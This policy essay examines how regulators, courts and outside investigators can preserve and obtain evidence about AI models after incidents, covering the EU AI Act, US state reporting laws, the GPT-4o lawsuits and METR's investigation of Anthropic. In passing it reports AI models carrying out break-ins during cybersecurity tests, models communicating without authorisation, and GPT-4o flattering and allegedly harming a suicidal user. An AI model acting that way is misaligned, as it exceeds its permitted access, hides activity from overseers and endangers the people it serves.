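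The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems, the products built on models. With some exceptions, the AI Office now supervises any system whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT and the Claude app. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, ask staff for explanations and record their answers. They may also order the company to give them access to the system, or to keep any data and documents they need to judge whether the company has complied. A company that refuses an inspection risks daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income.

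An order to keep data is the Act's best tool for preserving evidence about an old model. The AI Office could probably use one to preserve the model's weights, since they are a kind of data, though the regulation does not name them. It would have to issue the order before the company deleted the weights, and so before it knew much about what had happened.

The power to question people covers staff, but the regulation doesn't mention former staff, so an engineer who has moved to a competitor can apparently decline. The power is also limited by the right of entry, which covers only premises in the EU, while OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Officials can inspect remotely, which may help. A family could not count on seeing the answers, because the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

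### High-risk systems

The high-risk rules require more records. *Article 18 Documentation keeping*, RGPD's copy of the rule, lists the documents that providers must keep for ten years after a system goes on the market: the technical documentation, the quality management paperwork, any changes and decisions by outside certifiers, and a declaration that the system conforms to EU law. The list does not include model weights. *Provider deployer obligations*, an unofficial summary, gives a minimum of six months for logs that a system produces automatically. That is about six times the usual 30 days for API logs, but shorter than the year between Sam Nelson's death and his parents' lawsuit.

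The 2026 amendments delayed most of these duties. *Article 18* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates for keeping documents, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains which systems each date covers. The table lists these dates with the others that matter for an old model.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
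| Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Documentation of general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Most duties for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
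| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. If a provider withdraws a system before December 2027, the rules will probably never apply to it, because nobody redesigns a retired system.

The duty to report incidents starts in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. White & Case confirm that the delay affects only Chapter III of the Act, and this duty is outside that chapter. But Chapter III sets the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is hard to see which systems a provider would have to report on.

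### Serious incidents and altered evidence

Once the duty to report serious incidents fully applies, a provider will have to report a death within 10 days of learning about it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

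This protects the evidence only partly. The company has to tell the authorities before it alters the system, but it does not have to wait for them to examine the system first. The wording also covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, so it might not stop a company from retiring the system on schedule and routinely deleting the weights.

The law could require a company to save a full copy of a system, including its prompts and filters, before changing anything. A complete ban on changes would be dangerous, because users may need a quick repair. For example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering and started to withdraw it within days. A ban would have forced the company to leave that update running.

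The Code of Practice has a similar reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a company must submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The updates are sensible because first explanations are often wrong. For example, Anthropic replaced its July account of the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests about two months later.

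Each report must include a root-cause analysis. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the analysis should describe the model's harmful outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. That list doesn't mention training, so in a case like EchoLeak, a company could name the malicious email and the filter that missed it without explaining why the model followed instructions from an unknown sender. A regulator who wanted to know about training decisions would have to ask about them.

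### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Sidhu and colleagues explain that a developer in California has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. New York has adopted California's definition of an incident. An earlier version of its law would have applied only to harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

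The shared definition is still narrow. It covers certain kinds of deception by a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from theft of the weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of the model. Bad advice from a chatbot would probably not qualify, even if the user died. Anthropic's break-ins might not qualify either, because nobody was physically hurt and the company found no attempt by the models to evade oversight.

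The incident-reporting rules that Sidhu and colleagues describe also do not require a developer to preserve weights, training records or conversation logs, or to make its engineers available. A company could submit its report on the fifteenth day and delete the model the next day, unless another law or a lawsuit prevented it.

Evidence can also disappear before a developer knows there is anything to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38 per cent of the incidents. People may take months to connect a harm with a chatbot, by which time the default logs will have expired.

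### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while lawsuits over users' deaths were pending. More lawsuits followed, including one by the Nelsons in May and one that Kristie Carrier filed in San Francisco in June. Carrier's daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for more than a year.

Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep people talking, citing the model's memory of earlier conversations, its human-sounding expressions of sympathy and its flattery. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed the safety tests into a week and gave the model conflicting instructions that stopped it from recognising a user's plans for suicide.

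The complaint relies on Alice's saved conversations, OpenAI's public statements, news reports and testimony from another trial. None of these shows what the training rewarded. Plaintiffs normally get internal documents only after they sue, during discovery, when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other.

The conversations may be easier to interpret than the model behind them. According to the complaint, Alice started using an older model in 2023, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times between November 2024 and July 2025. The complaint describes appropriate replies in 2024 and increasingly harmful ones from April 2025. To test whether an update caused the change, an expert would need each version and the memories ChatGPT had stored about her at the time.

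The court may be able to decide the case without this. The complaint says a product is defective under California law if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. A jury could apply the first test mostly by reading the conversations. The second requires evidence about the design, including whether a safer one was feasible. The claims of negligence and failure to warn depend on what OpenAI knew or should have known, so the plaintiff would want internal messages and witnesses for those.

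California also bars developers from arguing that an AI caused a harm autonomously, so OpenAI cannot use that argument to avoid responsibility, even if nobody can explain why the model answered as it did. The family still has to prove that the product contributed to the death, but it does not have to find the cause in the weights or the training. This is fairer to the family, but a trial could reach a verdict without anyone finding the root cause.

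The complaint asks the court to order OpenAI to delete models and training data built from conversations with Alice and other vulnerable users, if the company obtained those conversations without proper safeguards. If the order covered GPT-4o's successors, it could destroy the evidence needed to find out whether they had inherited the same fault. A judge could avoid this by letting an independent custodian keep a sealed copy until related cases are over.

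In American civil lawsuits, the parties can usually summon former employees to testify under oath, which the EU's AI Office apparently cannot do. In 2026, former OpenAI board members and executives testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a case about the company's change from a nonprofit. They described disputes over leadership and over whether particular models had gone through safety review. Such testimony can show who approved a release. To learn why engineers chose a reward signal, lawyers would have to summon those engineers and know enough about the training to ask about that choice.

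### What courts have ordered OpenAI to keep

American courts generally expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and may penalise it for destroying any. OpenAI therefore had to consider what to keep when it withdrew GPT-4o, even though no AI law required it to keep the model. Because the duty covers only evidence, the company could still stop offering GPT-4o to the public.

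Courts can require AI companies to preserve logs. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, describes a copyright case over the use of New York Times articles to train language models. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, but she refused, saying it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

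The parties later negotiated an end to the order. From 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to save new logs in this way, except for selected accounts, but it had to keep those it had already saved. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom because of privacy law.

The order lasted about four and a half months, and Alice Carrier's last conversations fell within that period. If a user in Canada or the United States deleted a conversation that summer, a copy might still exist because of a newspaper's copyright claim. That would be luck, and a conversation from a year earlier would not have been protected.

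These orders concern logs and do not settle whether a developer must keep a model's weights. A plaintiff could use the judge's reasoning to make a good case that it must, since weights are also evidence that nobody can recreate after deletion. Weights are much cheaper to store than millions of people's conversations and raise fewer privacy problems. The harder dispute would probably be over access, because a company will resist giving its most valuable trade secret to an opponent's expert. The company might offer to run the expert's tests itself, but the expert would then need to check that the company had restored the right prompts and filters.

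Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a chosen user, region or product. A developer with such a system could save one model's logs before retiring the model, and would have no excuse for losing them after a complaint.

### Investigators who come by invitation

An outside investigator can sometimes get more information by agreement than a regulator can by law. After the four break-ins, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

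The permission to speak freely matters most for tacit knowledge. An engineer who worries about a confidentiality agreement will give the official version, and METR has already seen that an official version can be wrong. Access to other transcripts lets METR check whether the behaviour was unusual. METR will also investigate the January incident with Opus 4.6, the incident Anthropic has studied least. That investigation will test how much outsiders can learn about an older model while many of its builders are probably still at the company.

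But METR depends on Anthropic's consent and cannot compel anyone to talk. The agreement, as Anthropic describes it, covers current employees but not people who have left. Eight weeks is also short for a subject on which Anthropic changed its mind after two months, although the company says it will give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

People a company has not invited get much less. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic for the logs of the three incidents it had disclosed by then. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released them and had not fully answered most of his questions. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour, but he replied that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. Anthropic could decline his request because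 a letter from one congressman has no legal force.

Anthropic's September assessment met part of his request. The company published the transcript of the most serious of the four incidents, which involved Mythos 5, so that others could build on its analysis. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, so one transcript is a small part of the evidence, but any researcher can now check Anthropic's interpretation of that transcript.

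Casar had also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July or collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. According to his letter, OpenAI had admitted that in late May one of its teams saw models communicating without authorisation, but that nobody had passed on how significant this was. An investigator who read only the transcripts might never learn that anyone had noticed what the models did.

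### How air-accident investigators work

Air-accident investigators have most of the powers that AI investigators lack. The EU's Regulation 996/2010 gives them immediate access to the wreckage and control of the flight recorders. Nobody may disturb the site before they arrive, except for safety or to help the injured. Everyone involved has to preserve relevant documents and recordings. In the United States, an operator must preserve the wreckage and its records until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of them.

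The duty to protect the evidence therefore begins with the accident. An AI developer may have no such duty until a regulator sends an order or a lawsuit becomes foreseeable. The nearest equivalent in the AI Act, the rule against altering a high-risk system, applies only until the company has informed the authorities.

European air investigators can also summon witnesses and require them to produce evidence, and the regulation does not limit this to people who still work for the airline or the manufacturer. It restricts the use of their statements for purposes other than the investigation, though a court or another competent authority can allow disclosure. An engineer can therefore admit a mistake with less fear that the admission will be used in a lawsuit. AI company staff have less reason to be candid, particularly if families are suing their employer.

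The comparison between AI incidents and crashes has limits. A harmful conversation, unlike a crash, may look like any other until somebody complains. The evidence may be spread across a developer, a cloud provider and several other companies' tools, while wreckage is in one place. Experts can also work out how a part failed by examining it, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that well.

Even with these powers, the NTSB relies on engineers as well as documents to understand an aircraft. It invites the manufacturer and others to join the investigation as parties if they can supply qualified technical staff, but it does not let lawyers represent them. The engineers explain their drawings and test results, and the NTSB decides what caused the accident. This creates a conflict of interest, which the NTSB accepts because it needs the expertise. The AI Act, by contrast, allows a company's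 lawyers to answer the Commission's questions about a model.

### Documents without their builders

A right to documents is most useful to someone who knows what to ask for. If the Commission had asked Anthropic in 2025 for its policy on training against the chain of thought, it might have received an accurate document and still not learned about the errors in the code. The Commission can demand the same access an employee has, but an employee also knows which folder is out of date and which colleague to ask about a strange result.

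The Commission may hire independent experts, but the independence rules exclude some of the best candidates. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider, or any other AI developer, in at least the previous 12 months. An employee who left the provider within that period may be the only person who can explain its training records, but would probably fail this test. The rule is reasonable for experts who will judge the company. The Commission could still treat the former employee as a witness, but it has no clear power to make them answer.

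A model's builders would be easier to question before they leave the company. When the AI Office inspects a company, its officials can record staff explanations, and those recordings would remain available after the staff left. The officials would need to visit soon after an incident and bring someone who has trained large models and would notice when an answer did not match the files.
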